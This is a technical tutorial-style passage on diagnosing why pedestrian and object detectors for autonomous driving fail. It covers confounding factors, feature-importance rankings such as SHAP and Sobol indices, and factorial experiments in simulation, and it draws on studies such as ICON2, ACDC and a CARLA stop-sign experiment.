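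### How strong would an unrecorded confounder have to be?

An analyst can't tell from the data whether they have missed a confounder. Without assumptions, the data barely narrow the range of possible effects of darkness. Half the pedestrians in the example appear only in daylight, so their recall at night could be anything from 0 to 1, as could the daytime recall of the other half. The effect of darkness on recall for all 2,000 could therefore be anywhere from a gain of 37 points to a loss of 63.

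The range becomes useful once the analyst limits how strong the missing factor can be. Suppose nobody recorded clothing. Let dark clothing lower recall by g points, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of people wearing it at night and by day, among pedestrians at the same distance. Clothing then lowers recall by g·p₁ at night and g·p₀ by day, so

adjusted gap = effect of darkness + g(p₁ − p₀).

If the developer is confident that dark clothing costs no more than 15 points and is at most 20 percentage points more common at night, it can account for no more than 3 of the 7.25 points. Darkness then costs at least 4.25. For clothing to explain the whole gap, it would have to be 48 percentage points more common at night. (Dark clothing probably costs more at night than by day. The bound still holds if g is the larger of the two costs and the mix of clothing that the claim concerns lies between the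 day and night mixes.)

The analyst has to judge the values of g and p₁ − p₀, but can compare them with those of a confounder that is in the data. Distance lowers recall by 35 to 40 points, and far pedestrians are 50 percentage points more common at night, so leaving distance out adds 17.5 to 20 points to the gap. A missing factor would need about two fifths of that effect to produce the remaining 7.25 points. People who know how the drives were planned would have to judge whether such a factor exists. The bound also excludes uncertainty due to chance.

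### ICON2: a worked study

Sudhakar and colleagues carried out one of the few complete analyses of this kind on a driving dataset. They asked whether a detector works less well in poorer or richer neighbourhoods, and whether differences in the recordings could explain the result. They matched the GPS positions of BDD100K images from New York City with the median income of each area to form three groups of equal size: low income (up to $62,100), middle income and high income (from $93,400). They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on BDD100K.

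For cars, AP rose with income, from 48.7 in low-income areas to 49.6 in middle-income areas and 53.2 in high-income areas. For pedestrians, it fell from 38.6 to 37.3 to 29.7. The mean over eight classes also fell, from 38.4 to 35.4, so the average alone would have hidden the increase for cars.

They considered five possible explanations: object size, occlusion, time of day, weather and type of scene. To rank these, they calculated what they call ProxyAP. For car size, they took the AP for small, medium and large cars over all neighbourhoods (19.8, 54.8 and 77.1) and averaged these, weighted by each income group's mix of sizes. Small cars make up 43.0% of the cars in low-income areas and 37.4% in high-income areas, while large ones make up 18.6% and 23.9%. ProxyAP is about 43.8 for low income and 47.0 for high income, which suggests that car size could account for about 3.2 of the 4.5 points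 between the two groups. The method is the same as in the calculation that held daytime recall constant and changed only the mix of distances.

In the second step, they stratified by each factor in turn to control for it. Within each level of the factor, they computed AP for each of the three income groups and took the spread across the groups, then averaged the spreads over the levels. Before stratification, the spread was 2.38 for cars, 4.80 for pedestrians and 1.90 for trucks.

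| Factor | Cars: ProxyAP spread | Cars: spread after control | Pedestrians: ProxyAP spread | Pedestrians: spread after control | Trucks: ProxyAP spread | Trucks: spread after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 5.89 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 2.24 | 1.27 | 4.45 | 0.34 | 2.15 |
| Time of day | 0.23 | 2.38 | 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Scene | 0.20 | 2.17 | 0.02 | 4.85 | 0.44 | 1.86 |
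| Weather | 0.00 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 4.59 | 0.37 | 1.82 |

For all three classes, the factor with the highest ProxyAP spread also gave the largest reduction, which is some evidence that the ranking works as a quick screen. Sudhakar and colleagues call these spreads variances, but they are standard deviations. The three car scores have a standard deviation of 2.38 and a variance of 5.67. Controlling for size halves the standard deviation, as they report, and so removes about three quarters of the variance.

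Size does not fully explain the difference in AP for cars between high-income and low-income areas. Within each size class, AP is still higher in high-income areas, by 1.9 points for small cars, 1.7 for medium and 2.9 for large. Reporting these differences is more informative than reporting a spread, which does not show which areas have the higher AP.

The pedestrian results are harder to explain. Occlusion accounts for very little, since AP for unoccluded pedestrians is still 44.7 in low-income areas and 37.8 in high-income areas. Controlling for size raised the spread to 5.89. The mix of sizes is almost the same in all three groups, so differences in size are very unlikely to have masked a larger gap. The increase may come from AP itself, because overall AP, unlike overall recall, isn't the weighted average of the values for each subgroup. In low-income areas, the APs by size average about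 34 when weighted by the share of each size, while the AP for all pedestrians is 38.6.

Sudhakar and colleagues state that they found correlations and do not claim causation. They also controlled for only one factor at a time, because BDD100K had too few examples of most combinations. If occlusion and crowding together explain the pedestrian gap, their method could miss that explanation. Occlusion may also result from the neighbourhood itself, since some areas differ partly in having busy shopping streets. If so, controlling for occlusion answers a narrower question than whether pedestrians in that neighbourhood are at greater risk.

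### Does darkness hide the effect of weather in BDD100K?

In the same study, car AP was 48.9 in clear weather and 49.1 in all other weather. Car AP was also 7.5 points lower at night than by day, so darkness could hide the harm from bad weather if a larger share of the clear images were taken at night. This is plausible because clouds are hard to see at night, and annotators may label a cloudy night as clear.

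In the New York images, about half of the cars appear in clear weather and roughly two fifths at night (39% to 47%, depending on the income group). Suppose that 60% of the cars in clear weather and 25% of the others were at night, which fits these totals. The extra darkness would then lower AP for the clear-weather group by about 0.35 × 7.5 = 2.6 points. (This treats AP as if it could be averaged.) With equal shares of night, AP would be about 2.4 points higher in clear weather than in other weather, rather than 0.2 lower. Because Sudhakar and colleagues controlled for only one factor at a time, we can't tell from their results whether the real shares differ this much.

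The breakdown by income is inconclusive. In every income group, the car AP for images not taken in clear weather is within 0.1 of the AP for all images, even though about half of the cars are in clear-weather images and score roughly 3 points lower. The pedestrian scores for the two sets of images are also nearly equal. Perhaps the weather filter didn't work as intended. Computing the score separately for clear days, clear nights, rainy days and rainy nights would be a better test, if each combination has enough images.

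### Matching the place when recording

A team that plans its drives can do some of the matching in advance. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 4,006 images from Switzerland, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers drove each route again by day in clear weather, then used GPS to pair each image with a clear daytime one from almost the same position. Road type, buildings and street width are therefore nearly the same within a pair, even if nobody measured them.

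The pairs also help annotators label objects that are too dim to recognise in the adverse image alone. Annotators first marked what they could recognise in that image, then used the normal image and the adverse video to fill in what they had missed. A pedestrian from the adverse drive won't appear in the second drive, but a few seconds of the adverse video may reveal her.

The camera's position still differs in every comparison with normal conditions except the night one. The camera was in front of the windshield at night and in normal conditions, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Droplets on the glass are part of the effect of rain, but reflections from the glass could be mistaken for an effect of the weather.

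Sakaridis and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of daytime city images. Its AP at an IoU of 0.5 was 14.4 at night, 19.7 in fog, 23.9 in rain and 29.2 in snow. It was 25.9 on the normal images, which were combined from all four sets of routes. Detection therefore appeared better in snow than in normal conditions, but this comparison was not made within pairs.

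In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a newer detector on images from all the ACDC conditions. Surprisingly, it did worst on clear images, with an AP of 32.3, compared with 36.1 in rain, 47.0 in snow and 53.0 in fog. They found that the clear images contained the highest proportion of small objects and more of the difficult classes, which they consider a likely cause. Familiarity with fog can't be the main explanation, because a version trained only on clear and snowy images still scored 51.4 in fog and 31.9 in clear weather.

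The image pairs in ACDC, matched by GPS, show the same streets but different traffic. The team's selection method may have added to the difference, because Sakaridis and colleagues chose the adverse images by hand for complex and varied scenes, then chose each normal image by its position. An analyst using ACDC to measure how fog affects car detection still has to stratify by object size and class within the pairs.

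The pairs work better for stationary objects. Sakaridis and colleagues also tested segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. One trained on Cityscapes had an IoU for buildings of 75.4 in normal conditions, 73.8 in rain, 56.3 at night, 52.7 in snow and 26.8 in fog. Its IoU for poles was also highest in normal conditions and lowest in fog. No adverse condition improved the score for either class, which is far more plausible than the results for cars and people. The normal score again combines all the routes, so the small drop for buildings in rain may not be due to rain.

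The ACDC team allowed only one adverse condition in each recording. This makes each comparison with normal conditions cleaner, but the dataset has no rainy nights, so it can't show how darkness and rain combine.

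## What does a ranking of factors mean when the factors are correlated?

A developer with records of twenty factors will rarely estimate the effect of each one separately, because it is quicker to rank them by an importance score and start with the highest. But when factors are correlated, as darkness and distance are in the running example, several of them can account for the same misses. Each scoring method divides the credit for those misses differently, so the ranking may depend on the method as much as on the detector.

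### Scores for one factor at a time

Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares pedestrians two at a time. A pair counts as +1 if the detector found only the pedestrian with the higher value of the factor, and as −1 if it found only the other one. Tau is the average over all pairs, with a correction for ties, and lies between −1 and 1. In the running example, tau between night and detection is −0.30 overall, but −0.09 among near pedestrians and −0.08 among far ones. Most of the −0.30 therefore comes from the larger share of far pedestrians at night, but a reader can't tell this from the overall tau alone.

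Tau also misses relationships that go down and then up. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians easily from the front and the back but less easily from the side. As the angle increases from 0° to 180°, recall falls and then recovers, so tau may be close to zero.

Mutual information picks up relationships of any shape. It measures how much the analyst's uncertainty about one variable shrinks on learning the other:

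I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The mutual information between two variables is zero only if they are independent. In the running example, learning whether it was night removes about 8% of the uncertainty about whether the detector found a pedestrian, and learning the distance removes 21%. Once the distance is known, learning whether it was night removes less than 1% of the remaining uncertainty. The 8% correctly measures how much knowing whether it was night helps predict detection, but it is very little evidence of how darkness affects the detector.

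### Shuffling a factor can create settings that never occur

An analyst can account for several factors together by training a second model that uses them to predict whether the detector will find a given pedestrian. The usual choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become when the analyst shuffles one factor's values among the pedestrians.

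For a linear model, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the average increase in squared error from shuffling one factor's values as 2β²Σ(x − x̄)², where β is the factor's coefficient. This formula does not depend on the factor's correlation with the others. But shuffling can create impossible combinations, such as fog on a day with 20 km visibility, and the model has to make predictions for those too.

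A small example shows how much can depend on such predictions. Suppose all 1,000 day pedestrians are near, with a recall of 0.95, while the night drives are as before. Two decision trees can describe these data perfectly:

| | Day, near | Night, near | Night, far | Day, far (no data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits by distance first | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tree that splits by light first | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

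The distance-first tree has only night data for far pedestrians, so it predicts 0.50 for all of them. The light-first tree has only near pedestrians by day, so it predicts 0.95 for everyone seen in daylight. Both trees fit the data equally well, and neither predicts the true recall for far pedestrians by day, which is 0.60 in the original example. When the analyst shuffles the light labels, about 350 of the 700 far pedestrians are relabelled "day, far". The distance-first tree still predicts 0.50 for them, so light looks unimportant. The light-first tree raises its prediction for them from 0.50 to 0.95, so light looks very important.

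Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider methods that shuffle in this way flawed and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation. One is a conditional form of the measure. Conditioning generally means changing a factor only in ways that fit the values of the others, such as shuffling light only among pedestrians at the same distance. All the far pedestrians in the example were seen at night, so shuffling light among them changes nothing. The analyst gets no score for darkness at long range, which is right because the data contain no information about its effect there.

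Another of their proposals restricts the design of accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which are built from small changes in a factor. To study distance, the analyst divides it into bins of, say, 5 m. For every pedestrian between 30 and 35 m, the model predicts recall once at 30 m and once at 35 m, with the other factors unchanged. The analyst averages the differences within each bin and adds these averages up from bin to bin, which gives a curve of predicted recall against distance. The model never has to predict recall for a pedestrian at 32 m as if they were at 5 m. ALE can still extrapolate if the bins are wide, and it is of little use for a factor with two levels, such as day and night, because switching between them is not a small change.

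### SHAP values depend on how the unknown factors are filled in

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a single prediction among the factors. It starts from the average prediction for all pedestrians, then reveals one pedestrian's factors one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. This method comes from the Shapley value, a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To rank the factors, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value of each over all pedestrians.

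At each step, the analyst has to fill in the factors that are still unknown. Marginal sampling draws their values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known factors. Conditional sampling draws them only from records that match the known factors. In the two-tree example, if the analyst knows that it is day, marginal sampling draws a far pedestrian 35% of the time, even though no far pedestrian was recorded by day. Conditional sampling always draws a near pedestrian.

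The mean absolute SHAP values, in points of recall, are:

| | Light | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling, distance-first tree | 1.6 | 19.1 |
| Marginal sampling, light-first tree | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Conditional sampling, either tree | 8.8 | 14.2 |

With marginal sampling, the score for light differs by a factor of almost six between two models that agree on every pedestrian in the data. Conditional sampling removes this difference because it never uses the models' predictions for "day, far".

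It has a different drawback. Pedestrians are more often far away at night, so it attributes to light some misses that distance causes. If darkness did no harm and near pedestrians had a recall of 0.95 at night too, light would still score 7.9 points. A developer who read light's actual score of 8.8 points as the effect of darkness would be mistaken, because most of it comes from the route plan.

### Shares of variance, when the factors are independent

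Sobol indices, which are variance-based measures, make it easier to see where this kind of credit comes from. For a factor X and a result Y, the first-order index is Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y), the share of variance from the earlier list of sensitivity measures.

The total index is the share of the variance that is left when all the other factors are known:

S_T = E[Var(Y | all factors except X)] / Var(Y).

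When the factors in the running example are independent and their settings are equally common, light has a first-order index of 3.8% and a total index of 4.3%. The total index is higher because it also includes light's interaction with distance. The gap can be much larger. If Y is the product of two independent factors that each have a mean of zero, each factor has a first-order index of 0% and a total index of 100%.

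### An irrelevant factor that receives 64%, 32% or nothing

A ranking is harder to interpret when the factors are correlated. Iooss and Prieur (2017) work through a simple case in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. The output is Y = X₁, and a second factor, X₂, is not in the equation but has a correlation of ρ with X₁. Both factors follow a standard normal distribution. For example, Y could be the score of a LiDAR detector that depends only on distance, X₁, while X₂ is darkness, which was greater on the routes with more distant objects.

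Let ρ be 0.8. The best prediction of Y from X₂ alone is 0.8X₂, which has a variance of 0.8² = 0.64. Since Y has a variance of 1, the irrelevant factor X₂ has a first-order index of 0.64. Its total index is 0, because X₁ alone determines Y. X₁ has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 0.36. The first-order indices add up to 1.64, so they are no longer shares of the variance of Y. Kendall's tau between X₂ and Y would be 0.59, which would place X₂ near the top of most rankings even though it is irrelevant.

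*Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses four indices to separate the effects of correlation from those of interaction. It uses them to test whether an algorithm's output depends on a sensitive attribute such as a person's sex. The distinction matters there because an algorithm can disadvantage a group without using the attribute directly.

| Index | Includes correlation with other factors | Includes interactions | X₁ | X₂ |
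|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Yes | No | 1 | 0.64 |
| Full total | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.64 |
| Independent first-order | No | No | 0.36 | 0 |
| Independent total | No | Yes | 0.36 | 0 |

The independent total index is the total index defined above. To compute the independent indices, the analyst first removes the part of a factor that the other factors can predict, which leaves only 36% of the variance of X₁. The indices with and without interactions are equal in this example because the factors do not interact.

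The Shapley effect applies the sharing rule behind SHAP to the variance of the result. X₂ explains 0.64 of the variance if it becomes known first, and nothing more if X₁ is already known. Its Shapley effect is the average of these two contributions, 0.32, and X₁ gets the other 0.68. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, which makes them attractive for a ranking.

These numbers measure different things about X₂. The 0.64 is how well one could predict the result from X₂ alone. The 0 is how much X₂ would improve a prediction that already uses X₁. The 0.32 is the share X₂ gets if the analyst decides to split the credit for shared information equally, and it measures neither of the other two quantities.

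None of the three indices shows what would happen if someone changed X₂. If the route plan made the dark drives more distant, switching on the lights would not change Y. But if X₂ is the amount of rain and X₁ the amount of water on the lens, rain wets the lens, and an increase of one standard deviation in rain changes Y by 0.8. The variances and correlations are the same in both cases, so the indices are too. Bénesse and colleagues describe a factor like rain as having a "bouncing" effect, because it affects the outcome through another factor. The indices alone can't show whether one factor acts through the other or a common cause links them.

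### The same detector with a different test plan

In the running example, the detector's four recalls stay the same whether or not light and distance are correlated. But in the original drives, where they are correlated, the first-order index of light is 39%, its Shapley effect 21% and its total index 2.4%. (These are shares of the variance between the four settings. Whether the detector finds an individual pedestrian within a setting varies much more.)

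So the route plan alone raised the first-order index tenfold and the Shapley effect fivefold, and lowered the total index by almost half.

Iooss and Prieur found that a factor's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices for a linear model with two normally distributed factors, but not in general. For example, in the model Y = X₁ + X₂X₃ with standard normal factors, the Shapley effect of X₃ is larger than both its first-order and total indices when the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is between about 0.65 and 0.77.

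### Which factors can be dropped?

Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for finding factors that an analyst can ignore, because a value close to zero means that a factor contributes neither directly nor through its correlations. But an irrelevant factor can also have a value well above zero, as X₂ does at 0.32. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) calls this "Shapley's joke".

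An alternative, the proportional marginal effect (PME), divides the shared variance proportionally instead of equally. With two factors, it first gives each factor its total index, then splits the remainder in the ratio of those indices. X₂ has a total index of 0, so it gets nothing and X₁ gets everything. Darkness in the original drives would get about 4%.

The PME is also biased, towards the stronger of two correlated factors. Suppose two factors with equal variance are almost perfectly correlated and both affect the result, one with twice the coefficient of the other. The PME gives four fifths of their joint share to the stronger factor, while the Shapley effect gives about half to each. With real data, the analyst could hardly tell which factor was stronger. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), which applies both measures to estimates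 of the radiation dose from CT scans, advises using them together. If a factor has a large Shapley effect but a PME of zero, its importance comes from its correlation with other factors.

Every index in this family is hard to interpret when factors nearly duplicate one another. If a table contains distance, apparent height and apparent width, and each can be predicted almost exactly from the other two, the three split one Shapley share, so each may look modest. Their total indices are all close to zero, so an analyst who dropped every factor with a small total index would lose all information about distance. Bénesse and colleagues note that their indices also work for groups of factors, so the analyst can avoid this loss by giving the three a joint score.

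### Estimating the indices from recorded drives

So far the indices have come from known formulas or complete tables. The classic way to estimate them is to rerun a model with chosen inputs, which is impossible with drives recorded last winter. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) use existing samples instead. To estimate the first-order index of distance, the analyst sorts the data into distance bins and compares the average variance within the bins with the overall variance.

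Portone and colleagues found that this approach can bias the index noticeably, even in large datasets, when each bin holds the same number of samples, which is the usual choice. They also found that noise makes irrelevant factors look relevant. In a test with 1,000 inputs, of which 990 had indices near zero, the estimated indices added up to far more than 1. The researchers propose a rule for filtering out indices that are no larger than the noise.

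Total indices need much more data than first-order indices, because the analyst must estimate how the result depends on all the other factors at once. Da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023), in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels*, explain that the error of common nearest-neighbour methods, which rely on similar cases, shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√n when there are many factors. With twenty factors, hardly any two pedestrians are alike in the other nineteen. The first-order index is therefore the easiest to estimate from recorded data, but it also includes the most confounding.

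### Rankings for pedestrian detectors

*Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) is an early application of such a ranking to driving. The paper models the performance of camera-based detection from a set of influence factors and explains the model with SHAP. Its analysis covers missed objects but not false alarms.

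Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, compared 21 factors. They trained six networks on a synthetic dataset of more than 200,000 samples, and five of them also on CityPersons, a set of 3,500 real images. They calculated each factor's correlation with recall and plotted recall against the factor's values. They kept nine factors as "performance limiting". Occlusion was the strongest, and the others were distance, height in pixels, crowdedness, fog, road wetness and three measures of edge strength, which is how sharply brightness changes in the image.

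Bayzidi and colleagues kept the strength of the edges around a pedestrian's outline as a factor, despite its low correlation coefficient, because the plotted curve showed a clear relationship. They also rejected factors where low recall might only reflect a shortage of training examples, and suggested retesting these after adding more. That is a sensible precaution against one alternative explanation, but it doesn't deal with correlation between the factors.

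Bayzidi and colleagues acknowledge that a single image can be both crowded and occluded, which makes it impossible to tell which factor caused a miss. They therefore recommend evaluating each factor over the whole dataset. This helps only if the factors vary separately somewhere in the dataset. Throughout the images, crowded pedestrians are often occluded, and distant ones are always small. Some of the nine factors also mediate the effects of others. For example, fog weakens the edges in an image. The study also excluded pedestrians more than 50 m away, partly to make the other factors easier to evaluate. This narrows the range of distances and probably lowers the score for distance.

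Kuznietsov and colleagues applied three methods to the same data, so their study best shows how much a ranking depends on the method. They tested three camera-based detectors (FCOS3D, MonoDIS and SpatialDETR) and three LiDAR-based detectors (Megvii, PointPillars and TransFusion-L) on pedestrians in the nuScenes validation set. For each detector, they calculated Kendall's tau and mutual information between each factor and the errors. They then trained a random forest to predict the errors and ranked the factors by SHAP with conditional sampling.

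For the camera-based detectors, all three methods ranked distance, apparent size and occlusion at or near the top. These factors are correlated, so the agreement doesn't show how much each contributes, but a developer can be fairly confident that small, distant or hidden pedestrians are the problem. The LiDAR-based detectors depended more on whether the pedestrian was moving, and more often missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down. Box size and orientation scored much higher on mutual information than on tau, which suggests that recall rises over part of their range and falls over another.

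For missed pedestrians, the results for PointPillars changed with the method:

| Method | Stronger factors for PointPillars | Weaker factors |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Movement, speed | Weather, time, location |
| Mutual information | Movement and posture, speed, occlusion | Most weather factors, location |
| Random forest with SHAP | Length of the pedestrian's box, distance, location | Movement and posture, speed, occlusion |

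Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that some factors have a different influence in combination with others. They also mention the Rashomon effect, in which models with similar accuracy can have quite different structures, as the two trees did. Box length may also have served as a proxy for movement, since a person in mid-stride fills a longer box than one standing still. This could only be part of the explanation, because exact conditional sampling would still attribute some of that effect to speed. Wind direction and dew point also had moderate SHAP scores for PointPillars, though it is hard to see how dew point could affect a laser scanner in warm weather. Weather values stay the same during each 20-second scene, so a forest can use an unusual dew point to identify the scene, and with it the street and the crowd.

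Weather as a whole seemed to have little influence on any detector. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the data contain hardly any bad weather. Precipitation never exceeded 3.4 mm/h, while heavy rain starts at about 6 mm/h. Visibility never fell below 6.3 km, while fog means visibility below 0.5 km. The lowest temperature was 21.7°C. The readings came from the nearest weather station, where the rain may have differed from that on the street. The roughly 6,000 samples also came from only 150 scenes.

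A narrow range lowers every score discussed here. If recall fell in a straight line as rain increased, tripling the range of rainfall would multiply the variance due to rain by nine, even though each extra millimetre would still reduce recall by the same amount. The low scores show that light rain in warm weather did not stand out among the causes of error in these 150 scenes, but they contain no information about fog.

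Newer work gives more attention to correlated factors. *Beyond the Snowflakes* credits Kuznietsov and colleagues with highlighting that an analysis has to account for dependencies among factors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for objects on which a camera-based and a LiDAR-based detector disagree, and explains the disagreement by the object's attributes. Both detectors are compared on the same objects at the same distances, so the comparison between sensors is fair. However, the attributes can still be correlated with one another, so a list of those that explain the disagreement has the same weakness as any other ranking of correlated factors.

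### When a ranking can guide data collection

If a developer only wants footage with many misses, for annotation or training, a score that includes correlations is the right one. In the running example, the night drives contain about three times as many misses as the day drives, so the developer should collect more night footage, whatever causes the misses. This works only if the new drives follow the same plan as the old ones.

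A developer who wants to save on annotation needs the total index, which shows whether a label adds anything to the others. Dropping one label at a time and recalculating is safer, because two nearly identical labels can both have a low total index even if dropping both would lose useful information.

To choose which factor to investigate, the developer can group near-copies and look for factors that rank high under several methods. Occlusion meets this criterion for the camera-based detectors on nuScenes, and Bayzidi and colleagues also found it to be the strongest factor with other networks and data. Box length does not meet it for PointPillars, so before acting on its ranking, the developer could retrain the forest with a different random seed, or without box length, and check whether the order of the factors changes.

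An importance score is not an effect size, whichever method produces it. Mutual information, a share of variance and a mean absolute SHAP value have no direction, so a factor that improves detection can rank as high as one that harms it. These scores also depend on how often and how widely the factor varied in the test drives. In the example, the developer cannot convert light's first-order index of 39% into the losses of 5 and 10 points, and has to get those from the adjusted gap.

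A low rank justifies spending the recording budget on other factors only if the recordings cover the factor's full range within the ODD, in combination with the other factors. Otherwise, the low rank may reflect gaps in the data. For a vehicle that has to drive in fog, for example, the low rank of visibility in nuScenes is a reason to record data in fog.

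## How do designed experiments in simulation separate the factors?

Recorded drives often lack the combinations an analyst needs, such as distant pedestrians by day, but a developer can create them in a simulator. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, moved part of their study of pedestrian detection into CARLA, a driving simulator, because nobody can recreate the same pedestrians and surroundings under different weather on a real street. In CARLA, the researchers could thicken the fog while everyone stayed in place, or change only one pedestrian's skin tone or body size in the same fog.

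### Why independent settings remove confounding

In the day-and-night example, most of the night pedestrians on the route were far from the car. Suppose the developer instead builds simulated drives with 500 near and 500 far pedestrians in each lighting condition, and the detector has the same four recalls as before. Overall recall is then 0.775 by day and 0.70 at night. The raw gap of 7.5 points equals the adjusted gap for an equal mix of near and far pedestrians, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for distance.

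Once the developer sets the rain, location no longer influences it, so the causal diagram has no arrow from location to rain and the back-door path is gone. Setting a factor directly also controls for properties that nobody recorded. If the simulator replays one scene under both lighting conditions, every coat and parked van is the same in both versions, so unrecorded clothing can't explain any of the gap between the results.

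A simulated experiment excludes the effects of other factors only if the simulator holds them fixed. If switching to night also thins out the traffic, the measured effect includes the thinner traffic. One control may also change several things by design. The precipitation setting in CARLA adds rain particles, puddles and water droplets on the camera, according to the NIST study *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). An experiment with that setting estimates the total effect of simulated rain. To measure the effect of rain with a clean lens, the developer would need a separate control for the droplets.

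### One factor at a time, or every combination

The developer still has to choose which combinations to run. Suppose there are three factors, rain, darkness and occlusion, with two levels each. In dry daylight, a detector finds 95% of unoccluded pedestrians. Rain lowers recall by 5 percentage points, darkness by 5 and occlusion by 20. Darkness and occlusion together lower it by a further 20 points beyond their separate effects.

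A one-at-a-time design starts from the baseline and changes a single factor in each further run. The four runs give recalls of 0.95 (baseline), 0.90 (rain), 0.90 (darkness) and 0.75 (occlusion). Each loss is correct when the other two factors stay at their baseline values. But subtracting all three losses from 0.95 gives a predicted recall of 0.65 for an occluded pedestrian on a rainy night, and the true value is 0.45. The developer can't detect this error from the results because no run combined two adverse factors.

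A full factorial design runs every combination:

| | Unoccluded | Occluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Rain, daylight | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Dry, dark | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rain, dark | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Rain lowers performance by 5 points in all four comparisons, while darkness lowers it by 5 points for unoccluded pedestrians and 25 for occluded ones. A factor's main effect is its average effect across all settings of the other factors in the design, which is 5 points for rain, 15 for darkness and 30 for occlusion. Like any adjusted gap, the figure for darkness depends on the share of pedestrians who are occluded, which is half in this design. For a road where only 20% are occluded, the analyst can recalculate it as 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 points without new runs.

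The full factorial also uses more of the images to estimate each effect. With 800 images, the one-at-a-time design has 200 per run and estimates the effect of rain from only 400 of them. The full factorial has 100 per run and compares 400 rainy images with 400 dry ones. It uses the same 800 images to estimate the effects of darkness and occlusion. If the noise is similar in every run, the variance of each estimated effect is half as large as in the one-at-a-time design.

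### A stop sign in 972 scenarios

Vassilev and colleagues ran a full factorial experiment in CARLA. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, always on the same road. Five weather variables take three levels each: cloudiness, precipitation and fog density (each 0%, 33% or 67%), the sun's compass direction, and its height (57° or 23° above the horizon, or 10° below). The sign has four occlusion states: fully visible, slightly hidden by a parked ambulance, hidden more by the ambulance, or hard to pick out against a fire engine behind it. That makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Each fog level occurs in 324 of them, with the same mix of the other five variables, so those variables can't confound a comparison between fog levels.

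The researchers tested five detectors, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. At each distance, they took each detector's confidence that a stop sign was present, set values below 0.20 to zero, and calculated the mean and standard deviation across the five detectors. They required a mean of at least 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on a dry road.

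Dense fog and a low sun reduced confidence the most. For one of the detectors, YOLOv8, confidence fell as the fog thickened in all four occlusion states. Occlusion alone could also reduce confidence to almost zero. With no cloud, rain or fog and the ambulance hiding part of the sign, mean confidence was practically zero at 25.55 m and only passed 0.75 at about 13.5 m. Vassilev and colleagues present these results as curves and as heatmaps of two variables at a time. They don't give an effect size for each factor, so a reader can't tell how much fog or low sun reduces confidence on average.

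The researchers measure sensitivity by the standard deviation of the models' confidence, which can shrink while performance gets worse. In one scenario with an altered sign, the mean confidence dropped from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the standard deviation also fell. They recognise this problem and interpret a low mean with a low standard deviation as evidence that all the models are failing together. The mean confidence is the better guide to how much a factor worsens performance.

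The researchers also call the number of combinations a fundamental limitation, because it kept them from testing more factors or finer levels. A sixth variable with three levels would have raised the total to 2,916 scenarios, and using five levels instead of three for the weather would have raised it to 12,500. All of these scenarios would still show one sign on one road, in a simulator whose weather effects the researchers describe as simplified.

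### How four runs can triple the effect of rain

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, which the developer selects so that the factors stay uncorrelated. Here is half of the eight-run design for rain, darkness and occlusion:

| Run | Weather | Light | Occlusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | Daylight | No | 0.90 |
| 2 | Dry | Dark | No | 0.90 |
| 3 | Dry | Daylight | Yes | 0.75 |
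| 4 | Rain | Dark | Yes | 0.45 |

These four runs overstate the effect of rain, even though one of the two rainy runs is dark and one is occluded, and the same is true of the two dry runs. Mean recall is 0.675 in rain and 0.825 in dry weather, so rain appears to lower recall by 15 points, three times its true effect. The same calculation gives 15 points for darkness and 30 for occlusion, which both match the full factorial. A developer with only these four runs would conclude that rain and darkness are equally harmful.

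The error becomes clear when rain, darkness and occlusion are each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. In every run, the value for rain equals the value for darkness times the value for occlusion. In run 1, for example, +1 = (−1) × (−1). The analyst measures the interaction between darkness and occlusion by comparing runs where that product is +1 with runs where it is −1, which is the same as comparing rainy runs with dry ones. Statisticians say that the effect of rain and this interaction are aliased. By the usual convention, the size of the interaction is half the difference between the two losses from darkness, (25 − 5)/2 = 10 points. The estimate for rain is the sum of both effects, 5 + 10 = 15 points.

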